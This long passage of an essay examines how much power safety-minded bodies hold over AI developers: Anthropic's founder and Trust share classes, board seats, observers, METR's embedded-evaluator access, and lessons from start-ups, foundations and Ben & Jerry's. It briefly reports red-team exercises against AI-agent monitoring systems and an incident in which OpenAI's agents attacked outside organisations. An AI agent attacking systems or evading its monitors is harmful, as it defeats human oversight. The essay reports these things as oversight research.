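The first draft contained no special share for the founders, as Legal 500 notes in its comparison. Under that draft, the Trust would elect a majority of the board, and holders of ordinary voting shares would elect the rest. In August, Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes, and by late September the draft included them. The final version gives one Class F share to Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general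 shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

Anthropic explained that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also had a practical reason, since raising so much money had left its founders owning little of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 2%, very low for a founder who takes a company public. Without Class F, large investment funds could have outvoted all seven founders at the first annual meeting.

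The founders gained this power when investors were eager to buy. Aghion and Bolton's theory predicts that a company in that position will concede little to investors, and Anthropic conceded very little. The theory explains less about why the Trust's position weakened relative to the founders'. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written about unelected directors at AI companies, as saying that the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter the company's governance.

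It is unclear whether the trustees agreed to the changes that took away some of their power. The Trust had only three members for most of the weeks in which the founders' share took shape, because Stubbs joined five days before the public filing.

### Five classes of shares

The final structure separates voting power from financial stake more thoroughly than most listed companies' structures do. The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

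| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
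| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which don't let them vote against a cautious board. If they transfer those shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A shares, which the buyer could vote against the board.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have leverage through their cloud contracts with Anthropic. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them. If the board held back a model for six months, Anthropic would still have to pay. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could afford a delay more easily than most companies.

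### The seventh director

The board has seven seats. The Trust elects three directors by itself, and the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to an Associated Press report on the prospectus, carried by Boston 25 News. All four of the Trust's directors are "Class T directors", so Anthropic can accurately write that the Trust elects a majority, although it controls only three seats outright.

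The founders' influence over that committee comes indirectly from the Trust's power. Under Nasdaq rules, a company is "controlled" if one holder can elect most of its board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. The Trust's right to elect most of the board therefore helps a founder sit on the committee that can block the director who would complete that majority.

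Only the Trust can nominate the seventh director, and the founders must consent, so neither side can fill the seat alone. They would probably settle on someone acceptable to both, who could be a good judge of a real dispute. The Trust would find it much harder to seat a known critic of the chief executive.

### Who can overrule whom

If the trustees conclude that Anthropic's chief executive is about to release a dangerous model and he refuses to wait, they can't dismiss him or stop the release themselves. They have to work through the board.

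If the Trust's three directors want to replace the chief executive and the three shareholder directors support him, the seventh director has the deciding vote. If that director sides with the chief executive, the Trust can't bring in a different director without the nominating committee. If the seat is empty, the vote ties and the chief executive stays. The founders could cause such a tie by rejecting every nominee for the seat. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar point to the Associated Press when he said that the trustees would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

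Investors could do even less. Each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express. Together with the Class F share, the founders therefore have:

50.1% + 7 × 1.6% ≈ 61.3%

The other shareholders together hold about 38.7% of the votes, so they could not elect a single director or pass an ordinary resolution even if they all voted the same way. They can sell their shares or, if they own enough, sue.

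However, each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore settle any ordinary shareholder vote, although their own shares carry only about 6.4% of the votes. If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. Public investors would then have a lot of influence, because they and other outside holders own more than three-quarters of Class A.

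The founders can't remove the Trust's three directors by themselves, but they can overrule the Trust with the help of employees, according to thezvi. Employees can help because they hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. They receive these almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most therefore have the most votes, which favours early employees with large holdings as well as people with strong ideals.

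At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no vote on the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, but they reversed it by threatening to leave. Anthropic's structure gives its employees a formal part in such a dispute. This could make a crisis more orderly, since everyone would know in advance how to settle it. But if the trustees opposed a popular chief executive, they would face much the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's directors, and the charter would give that alliance formal power.

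Because of the founders' share, no coalition of other shareholders can now reach even a simple majority of the general vote without them. If any override by ordinary shareholders depends on that vote, outside investors can no longer threaten the Trust by themselves, and the Trust depends more on the goodwill of the seven founders.

### When the special shares end

The Class F share lasts until enough of the co-founders have left, with no set expiry date, and the employees' Class E shares end with it. Public shareholders would then elect the directors whom the founders now choose. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, because the people who can now overrule it will have lost their special votes.

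The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. These staggered terms could hinder the Trust as well as a hostile buyer, because Delaware's default rule would then allow directors to be removed only for cause. The trustees would need clear wording in the charter to keep their power to replace directors at will.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no duty to the mission gained control of the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Those provisions give directors a lot of discretion, so they would be a much weaker protection than a working Trust.

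The timing conflicts with Anthropic's 2023 rationale, which was that the Trust's power should grow as AI became more powerful and the stakes rose. Under the new structure, the Trust will be strongest after most of the founders have gone. Thezvi thinks that will be well after the point when Anthropic expects AI progress to become explosive. If so, the founders will make the most dangerous decisions before control passes to the Trust.

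### Founders as guardians

Whether this is a problem depends mainly on how far one trusts the founders. They left OpenAI in 2020, have at times differed from other developers on safety, and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. A committee of such people might well refuse to let a careless director join the board. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that he expects the company to put safety ahead of profit. He approved of this but thought it might discourage some investors.

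The safeguard is weakest when the founders are wrong. Each owned roughly 240 million shares before the listing and sold about 3.4 million of them in it. Even after giving away 80%, they would keep enough to care about the share price. They may also sincerely believe that Anthropic has to stay ahead of less careful rivals, which can justify almost any launch. Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, a group for pension funds, was speaking for shareholders when he said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves", but his complaint applies equally to safety.

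Seven founders with one vote each are a better check than a single founder with all the votes, which is closer to the arrangement at Meta or SpaceX. But their record of staying together suggests that they will usually agree, and so will rarely check one another.

The board's new safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, could provide a second opinion. Narasimhan's experience running Novartis is useful, since a drug company can't sell a medicine without testing it and getting a regulator's approval. But neither man is an AI specialist, and it is unclear whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

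Unlike trustees, directors can also own shares. Financial Express reported a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. Hastings has 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund that he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million worth. He could not take the fund's money back, so its purchase would create a weaker conflict than buying the same amount for himself. The Trust still supplies directors who answer to people with no financial interest, as it was meant to, but the directors have financial interests of their own.

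### What the listing adds

Investors don't seem to have minded the structure much. In the months before the listing, fund managers called Underwood to ask about Anthropic's business, and few asked about its governance. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, said, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Anthropic was expected to be worth more than $1.4 trillion, about 30 times as much as the next largest listed PBC, the software maker Veeva.

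Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports, and that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities. Shareholders who bought anyway will find it harder to claim later that a safety delay surprised them.

Their patience has not been seriously tested, because Anthropic came to the market with fast-growing revenue. According to The Irish Times, it is likely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in its first two years as a listed company. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She said competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions,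 for example, might make Anthropic reconsider its own restrictions.

A stock market listing should at least make the Trust easier to monitor. Gadinis expects much more information to come out, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking. US securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, and its executives know this, the company must also describe the disagreement. A director who lost an argument about a dangerous model could therefore make the disagreement public, but only by resigning.

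## Observers, advisory councils and outside evaluators

Observers, advisers and outside evaluators have no vote, and unlike a listed company's directors, they usually can't force disclosure of a disagreement by resigning. They see only what the company agrees to show them, and in most cases so far the company could end the role at any time.

### DeepMind's ethics board and the talks on autonomy

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 and agreed to create an ethics board, which DeepMind's founders had made a condition of the sale. Neither company published the board's membership, minutes or decisions. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

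If that report is right, the founders obtained far more than an advisory role. But the power would begin only once such a system existed and someone had declared that it did. Until then, the board needed regular meetings and a steady supply of information, and there is little public evidence that it had either. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes an early board meeting at SpaceX that left Musk unimpressed.

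DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more legal independence. They thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and one idea was a structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff in April that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

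Google never publicly explained its refusal, but money is a plausible reason. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In Aghion and Bolton's model, a founder who depends so heavily on one investor gets little control. The founders had much more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have gone to another buyer, and they used it to get a promise that outsiders couldn't check.

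### A review panel for DeepMind's health unit

DeepMind created an Independent Review Panel in July 2016 for its health unit, which was building an app called Streams for British hospitals. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel of nine public figures. The panel dealt with patient data and medical software, so its work has little bearing on catastrophic risk, but it left a much better record than the ethics board did.

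The panel could question staff, and it hired a security firm to examine DeepMind's systems. It published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, it warned that the health unit could gain excessive monopoly power and pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model.

The panel ended in November 2018, when Google took over the Streams team. DeepMind said the panel suited a British unit but not a product that Google wanted to offer worldwide. The cause was therefore at least partly commercial, though no public evidence shows that Google wanted to silence the panel. No contract or charter obliged Google to set up a replacement when it reorganised the business the panel oversaw.

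### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. They were to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose the members, and the council had no power over products.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. Google cancelled it on 4 April, before it met.

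Investors and customers had no visible part in this. Google gave in to a protest about who was on the council, which it could do easily because the council had produced no work and no outside body had appointed its members.

### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for only a little over seven months. The new board gave Microsoft the role when Sam Altman returned to the company in November 2023. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive, filled it and could attend meetings and see confidential papers. Microsoft gave up the role on 9 July 2024.

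In its letter to OpenAI, Microsoft cited the new board's progress as its reason for giving up its observer seat. Competition regulators probably influenced the decision too. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began examining the partnership in December 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such investments the following month. The European Commission had also examined the partnership. None of them ordered Microsoft to leave, and the British authority decided in March 2025 that it had no merger to investigate. But the seat was simple evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and Microsoft lost very little by giving it up.

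Microsoft lost little by giving up its observer seat at OpenAI because it kept its investment, its contracts and its position as a supplier of computing power. OpenAI said it would brief its main partners and investors at regular meetings instead. Apple, which had reportedly been about to get a similar seat, didn't take one. A safety body that lost its observer would usually have no comparable contracts to rely on.

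### From informal testing to a desk in the office

In the first half of 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found no sign that METR had special access after that. METR didn't regard the early tests as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that nondisclosure agreements covered the work, so METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders.

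By 2026 METR could publish quite sharp criticism. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. That spring, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

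In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to make outside evaluators' access to the company permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms: desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

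Altman responded that OpenAI would "do the same", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private. On 5 October they were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

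Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Their worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. Knowing how much computing power a developer spends on each part of training, for example, would help a competitor, but it also helps an evaluator judge how quickly AI is speeding up AI research.

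Anthropic published the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted.

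Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. A company that wanted friendlier reviewers could in principle keep a demanding one in the lowest tier, although Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review.

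Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The two are similar in daily routine but not in authority, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its regulator or send the examiners home.

### Money, and the fear of losing access

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for assessments that identify them, although the companies give it extensive free use of their models. It secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no developer can shut it down by withholding a fee.

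METR's independence from people with a stake in Anthropic is more disputed. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that foundations holding Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR. Protos did not check the claim, and Moskovitz said his family's shares were entirely in their foundation and brought no personal benefit. Even if Bass is right about the funding, that would not show that it changed any of METR's findings, and METR's verdict in May was hardly favourable to Anthropic. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing each donor's share of its income.

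The ability to turn evaluators away can also give a developer influence over them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some of their report. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got, but said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and edited the report.

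This is an unusually frank admission, and it makes a right to publish less valuable. Evaluators who expect to need permission to return have a reason to soften what they write, even if nobody asks them to.

### What the evaluators have done since

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A more ambitious assessment, of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, ran from 12 August to 29 October. It began a month before Amodei's pledge, so the pledge can't fully explain it.

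uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's account of that assessment in German. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. The site is a poor substitute for METR's own text, and the translation may be inexact. The account is at least consistent with the October terms, which protect METR's conclusions much better than its evidence.

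One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October. The project closely resembles the one METR did at Anthropic in the spring, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI has fulfilled its pledge of employee-like access.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed making them a legal requirement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi welcomed the commitments but thought that neither company had delivered the full access it promised, mainly because both have intellectual property to protect. The three excluded categories support his criticism of Anthropic, although six people with company laptops can still see far more than any earlier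 outside reviewer at Anthropic is known to have seen.

Checking Anthropic's latest slowdown would be a good use of an embedded evaluator's access. In November the company said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay. An embedded evaluator could look at the earlier plans, check when the training run started and publish the findings, which an outside director would rarely have the time or freedom to do.

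### What the White House accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends a weaker version of these roles to more companies. Donald Trump signed it in late September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

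The committee is the part most relevant to board representation. It is to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An evaluator who reports directly to the committee would give it information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee could both take on this role.

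However, the one-page accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It also does not explain how the outside reviews should work, so a company could hire a consultant on a short contract, let managers edit the findings and still claim to comply. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

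### Can a contract for access outlast a board seat?

| Role | Information | Influence | Legal basis | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Unknown | Reportedly control of future AGI; none visible in practice | Reported agreement with Google | Promised in 2014; no public record of its work |
| DeepMind's planned autonomy | None, never created | None | Never agreed | Talks ended in 2021 |
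| DeepMind Health's panel | Staff and its own security review | Public reports | DeepMind's invitation | About 28 months |
| Google's external council | None, never met | None | Google's announcement | 9 days |
| Microsoft's observer at OpenAI | Board meetings and papers | Questions to directors, backed by Microsoft's leverage as a supplier | Arrangement with OpenAI | About 7 months |
| METR at Anthropic | Staff and internal systems, with three exclusions | Publication, subject to redactions | Agreement with Anthropic | Employee-level access announced in October 2026 |
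| Evaluators at OpenAI | Agent monitoring, in a three-week project | Published findings | Public pledge; contracts private | Pledged in September 2026 |
| Outside auditor under the accord | Whether controls work | Reports to a board committee | Voluntary | Promised in September 2026 |
| Board committee under the accord | Reports from staff and evaluators | Directors' authority to get problems fixed | Voluntary | Promised in September 2026 |

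An evaluation contract has some advantages over a board seat. Shareholders don't vote on it, and new directors don't dilute it. An evaluator owes the company no fiduciary duty, so it can publish things that a director would have to keep confidential. The contract can also be with an organisation, which replaces staff who leave. Open Philanthropy lost its director at OpenAI because of Karnofsky's marriage, but METR could deal with a similar conflict by sending someone else.

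So far, though, the record of safety evaluators doesn't support the claim. METR's early access to unreleased models seems to have lapsed within months, while Karnofsky kept his seat for more than four years. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic would have to last until 2031 to match him. Protos reported in September that Anthropic's announced agreement with METR was for eight weeks, and CNA's account of the October terms mentions no minimum length, notice period or procedure for choosing a successor. Although Anthropic can't veto a report, it may be able to avoid later ones by not renewing the agreement.

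Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI outlasted its observer seat because OpenAI needed the computing power. An outside evaluator mainly offers credibility, which is valuable to a company trying to win cautious customers or head off regulation. But the company could go without that credibility for a few months much more easily than without servers.

An access contract would be more durable if it ran for several years, survived a takeover and required the company to publicly announce ending the evaluator's access. It would help even more if someone outside the company could enforce it. Kolter's observer right at OpenAI has this kind of protection because it comes from an agreement that OpenAI can't end without California's consent. Amodei's proposed law could do the same for evaluators if it also stopped developers from replacing them at will.

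## Evidence from start-ups and other companies with a protected purpose

The longest-lived safety seat at OpenAI or Anthropic lasted less than seven years, and there are far too few AI developers for statistical analysis. Researchers have followed the boards of other companies for much longer, including some where a statute, a foundation or a contract protected certain seats. Hardly any directors on those boards were responsible for preventing a catastrophe, so these companies are better evidence of how long a seat lasts than of what a safety-minded director would do in it.

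### How founders lose control of start-up boards

Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, studied 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with the notices that companies file when they sell private shares, and sorted directors into executives, investors and independents (those with no tie to the investors or management). They generally treated a group as controlling the board if it held more than half the seats.

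After the first funding round, executives controlled 48% of boards and investors controlled 20%. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62%. In between, many companies had shared control, with neither side holding a majority. The median board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who cast the deciding vote when the two sides disagreed. When executives lost control of a board, control became shared 71% of the time, and when shared control ended, investors took over 85% of the time.

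Investors own more of a company after each funding round, but this explains only part of the shift in control towards them. Ewens and Malenko still found the shift after adjusting for the founder's remaining stake, though they could do this only for companies that had disclosed their valuations.

Ewens and Malenko think early independent directors mainly mediate. If a first-round investor had an unusual record of replacing chief executives, the board was 19% more likely to have an independent director with a deciding vote. It was less likely to have one if the investors had backed the same founder before. Independent directors who joined later had more often run companies and sat on the boards of listed ones, and they seem to have served mostly as advisers.

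A safety-minded independent director would therefore have the most influence in the middle financing rounds, from the second to the fourth. Most of these start-ups raised money about every 1.6 years, so that period lasted only a little over three years. After that, the director could keep the seat but lose the deciding vote.

The study also supports Aghion and Bolton's prediction that founders give up more control when they need more money from investors. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so many internet start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers. In the industries that benefited most, investors became less likely to control the board than in other industries. Founders also kept more control when investors had more money to spend. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second financing round among companies first financed in 2003, but about 25% among those first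 financed in 2013.

An older study of venture contracts bears on the idea of a safety body that takes control once a model becomes dangerous. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, cited by Ewens and Malenko, examined 213 contracts and found only one that tied control of the board to financial performance and none that tied it to any other kind of performance. Founders and investors evidently found such terms hard to write or not worth the trouble, even for sales figures that an accountant could check.

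The data have some limitations. Companies in the sample were more likely to go public than other start-ups and less likely to be in California, where most AI developers are. Ewens and Malenko observed boards mostly at funding rounds and treated all investors as one bloc. Seat counts also don't show who knew what before a vote.

### Boards around a stock market listing

Ewens and Malenko's data stop when a company lists, but they review earlier research on boards at and after listing. Malcolm Baker and Paul Gompers studied 1,116 companies at the time of listing and found that those backed by venture capital had more independent directors. Audra Boone and colleagues followed newly listed companies for ten years and found that their boards grew mainly by adding independent directors. Venture capitalists often remained active on the board after the listing.

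A stock market listing therefore seems more likely to dilute a safety-minded director's influence than to remove the director. The new directors are independent of management, which may make them more willing to question a launch, but they are usually chosen for their knowledge of finance or the industry.

John Graham and colleagues found that the longer a chief executive stays, the less independent the board tends to become and the more often the chief executive also becomes chair. Because the companies mostly chose their own directors, these patterns don't prove that a long tenure causes a weaker board. A successful chief executive may simply face less demand for supervision.

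### German worker directors

Companies usually choose whether to give anyone a protected seat, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the seat from the reasons for creating it. A change in German law avoided this problem. German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints and can dismiss executives, and the law had reserved a third of the board's seats for workers' representatives. In August 1994, Germany dropped this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

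In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies that incorporated shortly before the reform with those that incorporated shortly after it. They tracked wages using German social security records, according to NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. As a check, they looked for the same difference among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

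The worker directors had no measurable effect on wages, pay inequality or workers' share of profits. But the long-term capital stocks of companies with worker directors were 40 to 50% larger than those of companies without them. Some economists had expected the opposite, because owners might invest less if workers could later demand a share of the proceeds. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the seats let workers bargain over investment or got workers and owners talking regularly.

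These seats easily pass the seat test, since shareholders can't vote them away. They did not raise pay, though many people would expect workers to use them for that. One possible reason is that workers have only a third of the votes. Another is that German unions and works councils already deal with much of what workers want. However, the authors' brief for the Cato Institute reports no larger effect in industries where few collective agreements applied, so the second reason probably isn't the full explanation.

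The result on investment is mildly reassuring for AI developers. Giving workers a third of the board seats did not scare capital away, although investors sometimes argue that directors with other priorities will do so. But investors could reasonably react differently to a safety-minded director, who may want the company to earn less for a while, than to a worker director, who wants it to survive and grow.

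### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling share of a business and has no owners itself. Such foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The OpenAI Foundation has similar control over its company, though the Danish foundations are much older and a public authority supervises them.

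In a 2018 paper, Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with others. The foundation-owned companies changed hands less often, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of this kind of ownership usually cite the research as showing that foundation-owned companies have a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, against 10% for other companies.

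Part of this gap may come from selection. Founders often hand a company to a foundation late in life, when it has already done well for decades. Suppose that ordinary companies disappear at a constant rate and 10% of them last 40 years. The share of 30-year-old companies that reach the age of 40 is then:

0.1^(10/40) ≈ 56%

If researchers counted from the year each company began, a foundation that took over such companies when they were 30 years old and had no effect on them would appear to have a survival rate of 56%. Researchers can correct for a company's age at the handover, but it is much harder to correct for its quality or for a founder who was already running it cautiously.

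Many ordinary companies disappear from the records because someone buys them, often at a good price. A foundation that won't sell its company prevents this almost by definition. That protection has some value for a safety body that would lose its rights in a takeover, but the company's survival isn't evidence that it kept to its purpose.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk with roughly 28% of the shares. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors agreed to step down after a dispute with the foundation, which thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation used its authority over the board because the business was doing badly, and a foundation that owns a large stake in an AI developer might do the same.

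### Ben & Jerry's and the board that Unilever couldn't dismiss

The closest parallel to a safety board is the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Unilever, a consumer goods group, offered $326 million for the company in April 2000 (Unilever, 2000). *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) treats as a legend the popular belief that corporate law forced the directors to accept. The founders cared about the company's political campaigning, and the deal kept an independent board to protect its social mission and the integrity of the brand, Just Food reported.

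On paper this board was very strong. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which presents the independent directors' side of a later lawsuit, sets out the main terms of section 6.14 of the merger agreement:

- The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the mission and the brand.
- They could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.
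- They chose their own successors.
- Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of them asked for it in writing.

The power over products is similar to the power OpenAI's safety committee has over releases. Unilever's chief lawyer at the time said the board would last forever and that Unilever could not "run out the clock". Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could also sue Unilever, at its expense, if it broke the agreement.

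The arrangement was vulnerable because Unilever now owned all of Ben & Jerry's. The independent directors held their rights under a contract, but Unilever, as sole shareholder, could change the bylaws. *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022) includes the merger agreement, which provided that the existing bylaws would apply only until amended in the usual way.

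The arrangement worked for about two decades, by the directors' own account. They say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted a standard that excluded genetically modified ones. These decisions cost Unilever money, but probably not much for a company of its size.

### The West Bank dispute

In May 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's values. According to the company's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), Unilever responded that it had always recognised the board's right to make such decisions. But the decision angered some of Unilever's investors and several American states. In June 2022 Unilever sold the rights to the brand in Israel and the West Bank to its local licensee without the board's consent.

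The independent directors sued within a week. That August, a federal judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, because the company had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December. Unilever promised to "respect" and "acknowledge" the board's authority and agreed to pay human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

The settlement did not last long. The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza. In February 2024, Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had told Bloomberg Television that the independent board's members "sometimes … give their views", according to Fortune (2024). The directors later added claims that Unilever had blocked a post criticising Donald Trump and had pushed out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. According to Claims Journal's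 *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever was preparing to separate its ice cream business and list it on the stock market as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a Unilever executive told Stever in February 2025 to "limit the board access to management", and warned that the board's behaviour would make things harder as the listing approached. Unilever disputes the lawsuit. If the Foundation's account is accurate, the directors were getting less information months before they lost their seats.

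### Ten days after the separation

Magnum separated from Unilever on 6 December 2025. It had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's special governance. Between 12 and 15 December, it adopted new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, and a new code of conduct that directors had to sign.

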